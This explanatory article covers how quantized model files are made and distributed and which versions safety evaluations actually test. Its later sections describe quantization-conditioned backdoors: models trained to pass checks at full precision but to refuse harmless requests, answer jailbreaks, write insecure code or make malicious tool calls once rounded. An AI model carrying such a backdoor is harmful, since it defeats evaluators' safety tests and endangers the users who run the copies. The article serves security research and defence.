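# Safety Testing of the Quantized Model Files That People Run

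## From released weights to the file a user runs

A language model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own hardware. Developers usually publish the weights at 16-bit precision, and published scores usually refer to this version, called the reference checkpoint. Many people instead run a smaller copy, made with a program that rounds each weight in the reference checkpoint to one of a small set of values so that it takes fewer bits to store. This is called quantization, and the person who does it is often neither the developer nor the user. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) reports that chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies, often made by a third party who ran a single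 command. If people test these copies at all, they test capability, and they assume that the copies still refuse the same requests as the reference checkpoint.

### Conversion and the memory arithmetic

Meta's Llama-3.1-8B is a convenient model to follow from release to laptop because it is the worked example in llama.cpp's *quantize* manual. Llama.cpp is an open-source program that runs language models on ordinary computers, and it includes a quantization tool. The process starts with a folder on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models. The folder holds the weights in four files, along with configuration files, a license, a use policy and the tokenizer, which cuts text into the word fragments, or tokens, that the model processes and generates.

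The model has about 8.03 billion weights. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, they fill 8.03 × 2 ≈ 16.1 GB. Memory sizes use binary units, so a laptop with "16 GB" of memory has about 17.2 GB in the decimal units used here. The weights would just fit on their own, but not alongside the operating system and the conversation. Q4_K_M, a popular type of build, has a measured average of 4.89 bits per weight, which reduces the total to 8.03 × 4.89 / 8 ≈ 4.9 GB, and the model fits. (The "original size" of 32.1 GB in the manual is for the model at 32 bits per weight.) The smaller file is also faster, because the computer has to read essentially all of the weights from memory for every token it generates. The speeds reported for llama.cpp are 72 tokens per second for Q4_K_M and 29 at 16 bits.

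Before any quantization, a script converts the folder to a single GGUF file. The ggml project designed this format to hold everything a program needs to load the model: the weights, the tokenizer, descriptive metadata and, in most chat models, the chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the model's input text. When the script writes 16-bit values, it doesn't deliberately reduce precision, but the conversion can still introduce differences. According to the GGUF specification, llama.cpp's version of a tokenizer may be less accurate than the original, so the model could receive different tokens for the same sentence. llama.cpp's guide for people adding support for new models includes a step, before quantization, that compares the converted model's logits (the raw scores it gives to each possible next token) with the original's.

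### Rounding to a grid

The basic rule of quantization is simple. Take a block of weights, find the largest in absolute value, and lay an evenly spaced grid of values out to it. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, write the rule for N bits as

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \mathrm{Round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where Δ is the distance between neighbouring grid values. Suppose that N is 4 and the largest weight in the block is −0.16. Then Δ is 0.16 / 8 = 0.02, and a weight of 0.053 becomes 3 × 0.02 = 0.06. The file stores the whole number 3, in four bits, plus one copy of Δ for the entire block. Whatever program later reads the file can recover 0.06 but never 0.053.

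No error in this block exceeds 0.01, half a step, except at the very edge of the grid. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) gives the standard approximation that the error's variance is about Δ²/12, where Δ is the step size, so each bit removed roughly quadruples the variance. Smaller blocks reduce the error because an unusually large weight coarsens the grid for fewer neighbours, but every block needs its own scale, which takes up space.

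K-quants, the most widely used family of GGUF quantization types, make better use of that space. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) described the algorithm in *Mind the Gap*, apparently for the first time outside llama.cpp's source code. The algorithm works on superblocks of 256 weights. In the 4-bit version, each superblock contains eight sub-blocks of 32 weights, and each sub-block gets its own scale and offset. The program starts from the simple scale above. It then repeatedly perturbs the scale slightly, rounds the weights again, and solves a least-squares problem for the scale and offset that best reproduce the original weights. After several rounds, it quantizes the scales and offsets too. In its basic form, the method uses only the weights and no text.

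A "4-bit" file needs more than four bits per weight because it also stores scales and offsets. In the layout on Modular's *block_Q4_K* reference page, a superblock of 256 weights takes 128 bytes for the 4-bit values, 12 bytes for scales and offsets, and 4 bytes for data shared across the superblock. The total is 144 bytes, or 4.5 bits per weight. The M in Q4_K_M stands for "medium" and means that some layers use a more precise type than the rest, which raises the average to 4.89 bits per weight.

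A name like Q4_K_M does not identify a single file, though. llama.cpp's quantization tool accepts an optional "importance matrix", which a companion program computes by running sample text through the model. The manual highly recommends using one. Other options assign a different quantization type to particular layers, overwrite the metadata or remove layers. Two people can therefore publish Q4_K_M files made from the same checkpoint but with different weights. The relevant unit for testing is the build, meaning one particular file produced with a given method, tool version and settings.

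AWQ and GPTQ, the two best-known methods outside the GGUF family, always use sample text. Lin and colleagues built AWQ on the observation that a small share of weights matters far more than the rest, and that these weights can be found by checking which parts of a layer receive large inputs when the model processes real text. They tested this on OPT-6.7B, an older model from Meta, using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text (lower is better). Plain rounding to 3 bits raised perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. Keeping 1% of the weight channels at 16 bits brought it down to 11.39 when they chose the channels by input size, but gave no improvement when they chose at random (24.23). Mixing precisions is awkward for hardware, so AWQ instead multiplies the important weights by a factor before rounding and divides their inputs by the same factor, which leaves the product unchanged.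 The spacing of the rounding grid barely changes, so the rounding error on those weights shrinks by roughly that factor.

GPTQ uses the text to correct errors as it goes. As Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, describe it, the method works layer by layer, looking for quantized weights Ŵ that minimize

$$\lVert WX - \hat{W}X \rVert_2^2$$

where W is the layer's original weights and X is the layer's input for the sample text, in their case 128 excerpts of 2,048 tokens each from random web pages. It rounds the weights one column at a time, and after each column it adjusts the columns still to come so as to cancel the error just made. On the 175-billion-parameter version of OPT at 4 bits, this raised perplexity only from 8.34 to 8.37, where plain rounding raised it to 10.54. Lin and colleagues object that GPTQ may overfit to its sample text and distort what the model does on other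 material. Whether or not that is a serious problem in practice, the choice of text becomes one more way for two builds of the same model to differ.

Quantization lowers scores on ordinary benchmarks very little until the number of bits per weight gets quite low. Kurt quantized the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B with 13 llama.cpp quantization types and scored each resulting model on five benchmarks, which cover grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), commonsense reasoning, instruction following, general knowledge and truthfulness. The table combines some of those scores with llama.cpp's measured sizes for the base model, which has the same number of weights.

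| Type | Bits per weight (llama.cpp) | Size in GB (llama.cpp) | GSM8K score (Kurt) | Average of five benchmarks (Kurt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F16 (16-bit) | 16.0 | 16.1 | 77.6 | 69.5 |
| Q8_0 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 77.5 | 69.4 |
| Q5_K_M | 5.7 | 5.7 | 78.5 | 69.4 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.9 | 4.9 | 77.4 | 69.2 |
| Q3_K_S | 3.6 | 3.7 | 68.3 | 65.5 |

Q4_K_M cuts the file size by 69% and lowers the average benchmark score by about a third of a point. One 5-bit type (Q5_0) scored slightly above the original, which Kurt reasonably treats as likely noise. Results like these are why people use 4-bit files without much worry. But none of the five benchmarks measures whether the model refuses harmful requests, so they don't show whether the copy kept the original's safety behaviour. Frantar and colleagues acknowledged a similar gap in 2022. They had looked only at standard accuracy metrics, and they called for a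 thorough study of how compression affects secondary measures, particularly bias.

### Upload, download and loading

The person who made the build then uploads it to a hub, usually Hugging Face. Quantizing a model requires no local setup, since Hugging Face hosts a page that makes GGUF builds on request. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) give the fullest recent count of these files in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*. As of April 2026, they found over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face, in about 180,000 repositories, and GGUF made up about 89.5% of the quantized model distributions there. That is roughly ten files per repository, which fits the common practice of offering one model in a range of sizes. They also observe that the original developers typically release only full-precision weights and leave community members to produce the GGUF files that users run.

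The GGUF format has optional metadata fields for the name of whoever quantized the model and the address of the source model. The format does not verify what uploaders enter in them.

Downloading is even easier than uploading. According to Hugging Face's documentation, Ollama, an application built on llama.cpp, can download and run any public GGUF model on the hub with one command. The documentation also lists prolific community uploaders as sources for these models. Developers themselves sometimes direct users to another organization's copy. For its Gemma 4 models, Google gives a one-line llama.cpp command that downloads a GGUF file from the account of ggml-org, the group that maintains llama.cpp.

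Once the file is on the laptop, the runtime (the program that loads the weights and computes replies, here llama.cpp or Ollama) maps it into memory. According to Qwen's *llama.cpp* documentation, the runtime converts the low-bit weights back into ordinary numbers as it computes. Kurt adds that some of llama.cpp's routines also temporarily round intermediate results, which introduces small errors. When the user types a message, the chat template wraps it in the markers that the model requires. The model then assigns a score to every possible next token, and a sampler picks one according to settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice is. The reply therefore depends on the weight file, chat template, runtime and sampler settings, which together make up the deployed artifact. A developer who tested the reference checkpoint may have tested none of the four in the form that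 the user has.

### Three reasons for a difference

The copy may behave differently from the original because whoever trained or redistributed the model was hostile, or because the conversion accidentally changed something.

A hostile trainer can exploit the rounding in quantization. Egashira and colleagues describe an attacker who trains a model to behave well at full precision and badly once quantized, then publishes only the full-precision weights. An honest volunteer faithfully quantizes those weights and uploads the resulting files, and users download a model that behaves badly.

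A malicious redistributor can distribute a harmful file even when the developer's checkpoint is sound. Fogel and colleagues consider an attacker who takes a good GGUF file, alters its chat template without changing the weights, and uploads the result under a plausible name. The attacker needs only an account that can publish files. Someone in the same position could also retrain the weights before quantizing them.

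A model's safety behavior may also change without an attacker. Rounding changes almost every weight slightly, and a small change in the scores can turn a borderline refusal into compliance, or the reverse. Kaya compared three small chat models with ordinary 4-bit builds of each. One became less willing to go along with jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), while another became more likely to continue a harmful answer once the first few words were in place. Neither of those two models shifted under a different 4-bit build. The effect can therefore go in either direction, and the bit count alone does not predict it.

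Suppose a developer tests the reference checkpoint and finds that it refuses what it should. How much this shows about a user's copy depends on who, if anyone, is hostile. If the trainer is hostile, the result is worth very little, because the trainer trained the model to pass that test. If a redistributor is hostile, the result may be correct but apply to a different file, so the user needs proof that the copy came from the tested checkpoint. That proof would not help against a hostile trainer, whose victims already have a genuine copy. If everyone is honest, the test presumably tells the user something about the copy, but how much depends on how far ordinary builds, runtimes and settings change the model's behaviour, which has to be measured.

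## Which version published benchmarks and safety tests measure

A user can learn about a copy from a test of the original only if it is clear which original the evaluator tested. So far "the original" has meant the 16-bit checkpoint, which is probably right for small chat models such as Llama-3.1-8B but wrong for several of the large open-weight releases of 2025 and 2026. Some developers trained and published 4-bit weights. One government evaluator chose the 8-bit version of a model that also exists at 16 bits. Other evaluators send their prompts to a hosted service and may not report its precision.

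### Releases whose original is already quantized

In August 2025, OpenAI published two open-weight mixture-of-experts models. Most of the weights in such models sit in parallel sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the expert weights make up over 90% of each model, and the company did the later stages of training with those weights in MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format. Each group of 32 weights shares one 8-bit scale, so the format takes 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits per weight. The larger model's 116.8 billion weights fill 60.8 GiB, an average of about 4.5 bits per weight, which is less than a Q4_K_M build of Llama-3.1-8B uses.

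OpenAI adds in the README of its *gpt-oss* code repository that it ran all evaluations with the same MXFP4 quantization. This presumably includes the card's tests for disallowed content and jailbreaks as well as its benchmarks. The published scores are therefore for a 4-bit reference checkpoint. However, NVIDIA notes that OpenAI's reference implementation converts all of the weights to a 16-bit format. The conversion doesn't restore the information lost in rounding, but it means that someone could truthfully describe the same run as 4-bit or 16-bit.

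Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, is a similar case. Moonshot used quantization-aware training, which simulates rounding during training so that the model learns weights that work well after rounding. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2-Thinking* (2025) reproduces the developer's results and notes that they are all at INT4 (4-bit whole numbers). The page recommends a temperature of 1.0 and three runtimes, but does not link the scores to any one of those runtimes. Moonshot's later 2.8-trillion-parameter model, Kimi K3, has MXFP4 weights, and Moonshot used quantization-aware training on it from supervised fine-tuning onward.

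Converting one of these models to another format rounds weights that the developer has already rounded, and the two formats generally can't represent the same set of values. MXFP4 can represent the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, multiplied by the group's scale, while INT4 values are evenly spaced. If the largest weight in a block is 6, the simple rounding rule gives a step of 6/8 = 0.75, so weights of 0.5 and 1 both become 0.75, even though the original and converted files are both "4-bit".

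The company VESSL AI published a conversion of this kind, made from Kimi K3, as vessl's *Kimi-K3-W4AFP8*. It replaced MXFP4 groups of 32 with INT4 groups of 128 and got 17.9% more tokens per second on the same hardware. It then compared the conversion's scores on four benchmarks, none of which measures refusal, with the published scores and found all four within two standard errors. But this is limited evidence, because two standard errors is 3.6 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and 7.7 points on a test of reasoning over long documents. VESSL AI also warns that its test software differs from Moonshot's. Moonshot copied two of the four reference scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models through their APIs, so for those two benchmarks VESSL AI compared a self-hosted copy with another company's test of a hosted service.

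### A government evaluation that chose the 8-bit version

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is unusually clear about which version CAISI tested. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, comes in 16-bit and 8-bit versions. CAISI downloaded the 8-bit version (FP8) and ran it on its own cloud servers, because this seemed to be the version Z.ai serves to users. It avoided Z.ai's API and third-party hosts, and warns that testing through them could give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

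CAISI tested the FP8 version of GLM-5.2 and found that it refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber prompts, but never refused during 10 tasks that involved developing software exploits step by step. To check that quantization had not significantly degraded performance, CAISI reproduced the developer's scores on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics competition. This is a sensible way to detect a broken installation, but it measures capability, so it doesn't show whether the 16-bit version would have refused the same prompts.

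CAISI tested the model at FP8 precision to match Z.ai's hosted service, but left out system-level safeguards, such as separate filters, to match what people get when they host the model themselves. This combination is reasonable because people who host the model themselves can also download the FP8 files. However, CAISI did not test the 4-bit GGUF files that someone might run on a laptop.

CAISI states that it used developer-recommended settings for temperature, token limits and the system prompt, but it doesn't publish most of the values or name the runtime or chat template. It does publish the answer-format prompt from Z.ai that it used on the mathematics benchmarks, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. Kurt measured an average loss of about a third of a point from Q4_K_M. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable because the models and benchmarks differ, but leaving an instruction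 out of the prompt evidently can lower scores more than 4-bit quantization does.

CAISI's shorter reports give fewer details. CAISI (2026) also ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own hardware with recommended settings, but its report does not state the precision or runtime. For Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI refers readers to an earlier report for its methods. It scored the model at 56.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, while Moonshot reported 71.3%. On the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro, CAISI's score was higher, at 89.3% compared with Moonshot's 84.6%. CAISI has said that its SWE-bench scores in general tend to be low, probably because of differences in system prompt, agent software and token budget. Nothing suggests that precision caused either gap, but readers cannot rule it out from the scores alone.

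Evaluators sometimes test a model before its weights are public. When UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, they ran only a selection of cyber tests because of the model's hosting setup. Moonshot released the weights afterwards, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The institutes presumably used a hosted service, so strictly speaking they didn't test any file that users can download.

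### Leaderboards, then and now

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, the best-known public leaderboard for open models, recorded each model's precision and the exact version of its files. The leaderboard, now retired, ran every submission on Hugging Face's own cluster. According to its *FAQ*, the same model could appear several times, for example at float16 and at 4 bits, so people could see the effect of quantization. Submitters could also choose whether to apply a chat template.

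However, a "4bit" row described a model that existed only on the leaderboard's cluster, not a file that anyone was distributing. In *Can quantization format be added?*, a user named sgjohnson asked for a column to distinguish formats such as GGUF. A maintainer replied that "4bit" and "8bit" meant the leaderboard's software had quantized the model on the fly, while "GPTQ" meant a user had quantized it beforehand. Conversion could also go unnoticed with 32-bit models. In *float32*, a maintainer told Stark2008 that the leaderboard would run a 32-bit submission at 16 bits.

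In another thread, *Add option for native quantization format (as default) for model submissions form*, the maintainers explained this design. When the leaderboard started, developers mostly stored models at high precision, and converting them on the fly allowed a comparison with the originals. By the time of the thread, many models were already stored in quantized form.

By contrast, Artificial Analysis, whose index is among the most cited today, doesn't list precision or runtime among the general settings in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Those settings include limits on output length and a temperature of 0 for ordinary models and 0.6 for reasoning models, unless the developer recommends something else. The omission hardly matters for a closed model, since nobody but the developer can run it. But an open model can have many hosts, and Artificial Analysis acknowledges in its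 *Benchmarking Methodology* that different providers may offer the same model. Moonshot AI complains in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* that its model performs inconsistently across hosts. The programmer Simon Willison concluded in August 2025 that even knowing a host's quantization isn't necessarily enough to predict how well its copy will perform.

### Safety benchmarks leave the configuration to the tester

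A standard safety benchmark is mostly a list of prompts with a way of grading the replies. XSTest, for instance, includes 250 safe prompts that an overcautious model might refuse. Whoever runs the benchmark chooses the precision, runtime, template and sampler, so the score depends on those choices as well as on the model.

Kaya describes the test setup fairly completely in a comparison of small chat models that used XSTest and two sets of harmful prompts. Kaya names the 16-bit format of the original models, the conversion tool and its version (mlx-lm 0.32.2), the default chat templates, greedy decoding (always taking the highest-scoring token) and a limit of 128 new tokens. Kaya also fixed the date in Llama's template, which otherwise inserts the current date and so changes the prompt each day. The table lists this alongside the other cases.

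| Test | Precision | Runtime | Template or prompt | Sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss capability scores, OpenAI | MXFP4 | Not given with the scores | OpenAI's own chat format, default system prompt | Reasoning level only |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, reproduced by NVIDIA | INT4 | Three recommended, none tied to the scores | A suggested system prompt | Temperature 1.0 recommended |
| Kimi K3, reproduced by vessl | MXFP4 release | Three recommended elsewhere; agent software named for many tests | Not given as a general setting | Temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95 or 1.0 |
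| GLM-5.2, CAISI | FP8 | Not named | Recommended system prompt; template not named | "Developer-recommended", few values |
| Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis | Not in the general settings | Not in the general settings | Prompts published | Temperature 0 or 0.6 by default |
| Small chat models, Kaya | 16-bit, plus each build | mlx-lm 0.32.2; llama.cpp for GGUF builds | Default templates, date fixed | Greedy, 128 tokens |

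### How common the gaps are

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and checked whether each came with the settings needed to rerun it. They grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Of these, 96.5% lacked at least one setting from a minimal list, and 93.9% lacked the temperature. For ordinary benchmarks, the list contains only temperature and the maximum number of output tokens. For 180 model–benchmark pairs that both the developer and an outside party had reported, the outside parties filled in 16.6% of the fields on average and the developers filled in 0.0%.

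These numbers probably overstate how much the original documents leave out, because they measure what reached a database built from evaluation logs, leaderboard pages and contributions. Moonshot does publish temperatures, and Z.ai's card for *GLM-5.3*, the successor to GLM-5.2, gives the temperature, token limit and exact version of the agent software for one of its cyber benchmarks. But the numbers also miss some omissions, because the minimal list has no entry for precision or runtime. A result can meet it without any indication of whether the model ran at 4 bits or 16.

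In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes, published advice for outside evaluators. *Best Practice* (2026) asks them to record which provider served the model and any known serving details, since quantization, runtime bugs or a wrong chat template may have degraded the model without an obvious effect on average scores. It also suggests a small trial run to see whether results roughly match the developer's. CAISI made the same check, and it has the same limit here, because matching capability scores don't establish that refusals match too. *Best Practice* puts refusal testing outside its scope.

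### Reading a score that has no configuration

A reader who has only a model's name and a score can still narrow down which version was tested. A developer's own score most likely comes from the weights as released, so a natively 4-bit model was probably tested at 4 bits. If the developer released two precisions, the name doesn't show which one was tested. For GLM-5.3, the standard launch command in vLLM's *GLM 5.3* guide loads Z.ai's main repository as an 8-bit checkpoint, so "the official weights" need not mean 16-bit ones. If the evaluator used an API, the score is for the precision the host was running at the time.

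The score also shows that at least one configuration of the model reached it, which is quite useful to know for dangerous capabilities. If one configuration can write working exploits, anyone who can reproduce it can get the same help, even if other copies do badly. Refusal rates are much less useful because ordinary 4-bit builds have both raised and lowered them. If one configuration declines 95% of harmful requests, a user's copy may decline more or fewer.

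Subtracting a copy's score from the published one is also an unreliable way to measure the effect of quantization. Two careful testers got scores 15 points apart on Kimi K2 Thinking with no known difference in precision, a gap much larger than the effect most 4-bit builds would have. Kurt avoided this problem by running the 16-bit model through the same software as the 13 quantized ones. For gpt-oss or Kimi K3, the equivalent baseline is the developer's own 4-bit file, rerun by whoever tests the copy.

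## Attacks that appear only after quantization

Even when the test configuration is fully documented, a safety score applies only to the weights that were tested, and quantization changes those weights. The quantized model usually behaves much like the original, but a hostile trainer can make a model that misbehaves only after it is quantized. Researchers call this a quantization-conditioned attack.

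### Two originals, one quantized model

On a rounding grid with a step of 0.1, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 rounds to 0.3, which the quantized file stores as the whole number 3. If two reference checkpoints are identical except that one weight is 0.34 in the first and 0.26 in the second, they produce the same quantized model, as long as the grid is the same for both. Nobody can tell from the quantized file which checkpoint it came from.

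With simple rounding, the checkpoints that round to a particular quantized model form a box with one dimension per weight. Each side is the range within which that weight can move without changing its rounded value. In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) prove that two checkpoints in the same box can behave differently. If a weight affects the model's output on some input, moving that weight within its range changes the full-precision output but leaves the quantized model exactly the same.

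The proof guarantees only some difference, which could be tiny. Moving one weight from 0.26 to 0.34 would barely affect a real model. But a model has billions of weights, and training can move them all slightly in a coordinated way. Researchers had to find out by experiment whether the box contains both a well-behaved checkpoint and a badly behaved one.

### How an attacker uses the box

In outline, the attacker first trains a model to misbehave and records what its weights round to. They then retrain the full-precision model to behave well, keeping each weight within the range that rounds to the same value, and publish the result. A weight that was 0.26 in the badly behaved model might be 0.34 in the published checkpoint, but both round to 0.3 in the user's quantized copy. Quantization brings back the bad behavior by discarding the small corrections that made the published checkpoint behave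 well.

*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to demonstrate these attacks on language models. Researchers had already demonstrated them on small image classifiers. The paper targeted three simple rounding formats, the 8-bit LLM.int8() and the 4-bit NF4 and FP4, which people often apply while loading a model. One of the attacked models was StarCoder-3b, a small model for writing code. Before quantization, 82.6% of the attacked model's code completions were free of the vulnerabilities that an automated analyzer looked for, compared with 70.5% for the original model. After quantization to 8 bits, the figure fell to 2.8%.

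### Why k-quants looked harder to exploit

In those simple formats, the largest weight in a block sets the scale for the whole block. An attacker can leave that weight unchanged, which fixes the grid of quantized values, and then calculate the exact range within which every other weight can move and still round to the same value. This calculation is infeasible for K-quants, because their scales and offsets depend on all the weights in a sub-block, so changing one weight can shift the grid for the others. Until 2025, nobody had shown whether this complexity protected the people who use GGUF files.

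In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira and colleagues found that an attacker doesn't need to know exactly how far each weight can move without rounding differently. They estimated a range for each weight from the gap between the weight and its rounded value, and accepted that some weights would round differently. On LLM.int8() and NF4, where they could compare the two approaches, the estimated ranges were a quarter to a third as wide as the exact ones, but still wide enough for the retraining to work.

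They tested the attack on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights and on Llama 3.1 8B, using nine k-quant types from 2 to 6 bits. The attacker aimed to make the quantized model either write insecure code, refuse harmless requests with plausible excuses, or mention McDonald's in its answers. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B when the attack targeted Q4_K_M. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

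| Measure | Original model, full precision | Attacked model, full precision | Attacked model, Q4_K_M | MMLU of attacked model, full precision and Q4_K_M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code completions with no detected vulnerability | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% | 65.7 and 64.6 |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% | 65.8 and 65.4 |
| Replies containing the planted keyword | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% | 65.6 and 64.7 |

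The MMLU scores fall by about a point or less, as a user would expect from an ordinary 4-bit copy, so a capability check would not raise suspicion. At full precision, the attacked model wrote safer code than the original, so a user comparing the two checkpoints for security would have picked the attacked one.

The attack also worked at 6 bits, where the share of secure completions fell from 100.0% to 19.0% even though the finer grid leaves each weight less room to move. An attacker doesn't have to guess which k-quant type people will download, because a single checkpoint can target all nine. When Egashira and colleagues tested such a checkpoint, secure completions ranged from 11.3% to 44.4% depending on the type, compared with 100.0% at full precision. The keyword rate varied more, from 23.9% to 85.9%.

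In a separate experiment on safety training, 4.3% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against the attacked version of Llama 3.2 1B at full precision, compared with 20.0% against Meta's original. When the attacked model was quantized to Q4_K_M, 92.0% succeeded. The quantized rates for three other small chat models were 75.0%, 93.3% and 93.7%. All four models still refused very few harmless requests, so they would have seemed normal in everyday use.

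The technique worked less well outside GGUF. Egashira and colleagues tested it on Qwen2.5 1.5B with GPTQ and with HQQ, a method that uses no sample text. Secure completions fell from 88.4% to 13.0% under HQQ, about as far as under GGUF, but only from 96.0% to 42.6% under GPTQ. The keyword attack barely worked on either, succeeding in 1.3% and 1.1% of replies, compared with 40.2% under GGUF. Given these results, a user in 2025 could reasonably have thought that GPTQ gave some protection.

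### The person who quantizes the model is honest

In this threat model, the attacker can study the quantization method but can't change it, and loses all control once the checkpoint is public. Users usually quantize the checkpoint themselves when the format is simple, while volunteers often do it for k-quants, which take more computation. In both cases, the person quantizing the checkpoint is honest, runs unmodified software and makes no mistakes.

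This attack defeats several natural precautions. Testing the reference checkpoint more thoroughly doesn't help, because the checkpoint really does behave well before quantization. A user who distrusts the volunteer and quantizes the checkpoint personally gets the same harmful model. A signature confirming the file's origin would be accurate, and a check that every weight lies within normal rounding error would pass, because the weights were only rounded in the normal way. To judge the quantized copy, the user needs either evidence from that copy itself or a reason to trust whoever trained the checkpoint.

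The risk depends largely on who published the checkpoint. For Llama-3.1-8B as Meta published it, the attacker would have to be Meta or someone able to replace Meta's files. An attack is more plausible in a fine-tuned version from an unknown account. These experiments model that case, since the attacker starts from another developer's finished model. If a model is released at 4 bits, as gpt-oss was, and people test and run those same 4-bit weights, the attacker has no difference between the two to exploit. Converting the model to another format could introduce one.

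### Attacks published in 2026

GPTQ had appeared safe, but *Widening the Gap* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, 2026) describes the first attack to work consistently on AWQ, GPTQ and I-quants, a GGUF family that uses sample text. The attack exploits the way one very large weight widens the rounding step for its whole block. If the largest weight in a 4-bit block is 0.16, the step is 0.02 and a weight of 0.04 is unchanged. If the largest weight is 0.8, the step is 0.1 and 0.04 rounds to zero. An attacker who plants such outliers can predict which parts of the model will become zero when quantized, without calculating ranges.

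Later in the year, Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026), in *All-in-One*, built checkpoints that turn harmful under any of 13 common modifications: five quantization methods, five ways of pruning (removing weights or layers) and three ways of merging a model with another. They treated each modification as a random disturbance of the weights, and trained the model to behave well without the disturbance and badly with it. They tested four models and three attack goals, and the bad behaviour appeared in at least 20% of trials in 137 of the 156 combinations of model, goal and modification. The 20% threshold is fairly low, and results vary a lot between quantization methods.

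| Version of the attacked model | Llama 3.1 8B, harmful requests answered | Qwen3 4B, harmful requests answered | Llama 3.1 8B, planted keyword | Qwen3 4B, planted keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before quantization | 6% | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| NF4 | 76% | 71% | 97% | 98% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 45% | 93% | 17% | 96% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 53% | 31% | 86% | 96% |
| Q4_K_M | 11% | 45% | 92% | 10% |

If the trainer may be hostile, a clean result for one build is weak evidence about another build of the same checkpoint. The Q4_K_M build of the attacked Llama model gave harmful answers 11% of the time, hardly more than the 7% for the unattacked original, so someone who tested only that build might have concluded that the model was fine. The AWQ build of the same checkpoint gave harmful answers 53% of the time. Results can vary even when the method and bit count are the same. With GPTQ at 4 bits, the keyword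 rate for Llama was 16% when the sample text came from one web collection and between 82% and 95% with three other collections.

Dardini and colleagues found that results varied similarly when an attacker guessed the wrong format. They trained a translation model to swap "friend" and "enemy" in military messages after 8-bit quantization, and it swapped 84% of the terms. Under NF4 it swapped 46%, and under two other 4-bit formats only 5%. With a second translation model, the rate fell from 86% under 8-bit quantization to about 5% under NF4. Choosing an unusual format may therefore defeat some attacks, but users can't know which ones. Attacks on the simple formats that users apply themselves have also become stronger. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of up to 97.7% for jailbreaks.

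An attacker may not need to control the model. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, left the base model untouched and hid the attack in an adapter, a small add-on file that adjusts a model for a particular task. One of their adapters turns Llama-3.1-8B into a content filter. At full precision, it wrongly passed 7.3% of requests in a prohibited category, the same rate as the genuine adapter. Once they quantized the base model to NF4, the hostile adapter passed 70.7% and the genuine one 7.7%. Comparing the two adapters separates the effect of the attack from that of ordinary rounding. The attack also worked on formats that they had not used in training. On a Q4_K_M base, a hostile adapter for classifying financial news relabelled 44% of negative items as neutral, compared with 1.7% for the genuine adapter.

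Trusting the developer of the base model is not enough for users who add components from elsewhere. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) describes an attack triggered by pruning alone, without quantization. Further training by the user may not remove the problem. *Durable Quantization Conditioned Misalignment Attack on Large Language Models* presents a quantization-triggered attack designed to survive later fine-tuning, and in a preliminary experiment for *All-in-One*, harmless fine-tuning could trigger that paper's attack.

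Attacks can do more harm when a model calls software tools, because a program may carry out the model's output without anyone reading it. In *AGENTQ*, Liu and Yan (2026) attacked six models that call tools, such as those for sending data or scheduling payments. None of the models misbehaved at full precision. After quantization, the attacks succeeded between 76% and 100% of the time, based on whichever of three simple formats gave the strongest effect for each combination of model and task. In one demonstration, they served the same 9-billion-weight model twice from byte-identical files, which would have the same fingerprint, and changed only the setting that tells the runtime to quantize on loading. The model behaved normally when served at 16 bits but made the malicious call every time when served in NF4.

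### Testing the copy instead

Some of these attacks would be easy to catch in the quantized model. If a keyword appears in 86.9% of replies, the chance that five unrelated replies all lack it is about 1 in 26,000 (0.131⁵). Insecure code is less obvious, but the same analyzer that found no problem with the reference checkpoint would flag the quantized copy. Li and colleagues gave each adapter the same prompts before and after quantizing the base model and looked for new errors. They flagged the hostile adapter in at least 99 of 100 batches of prompts for each of 15 combinations of task and format, and wrongly flagged the genuine one in at most 4.

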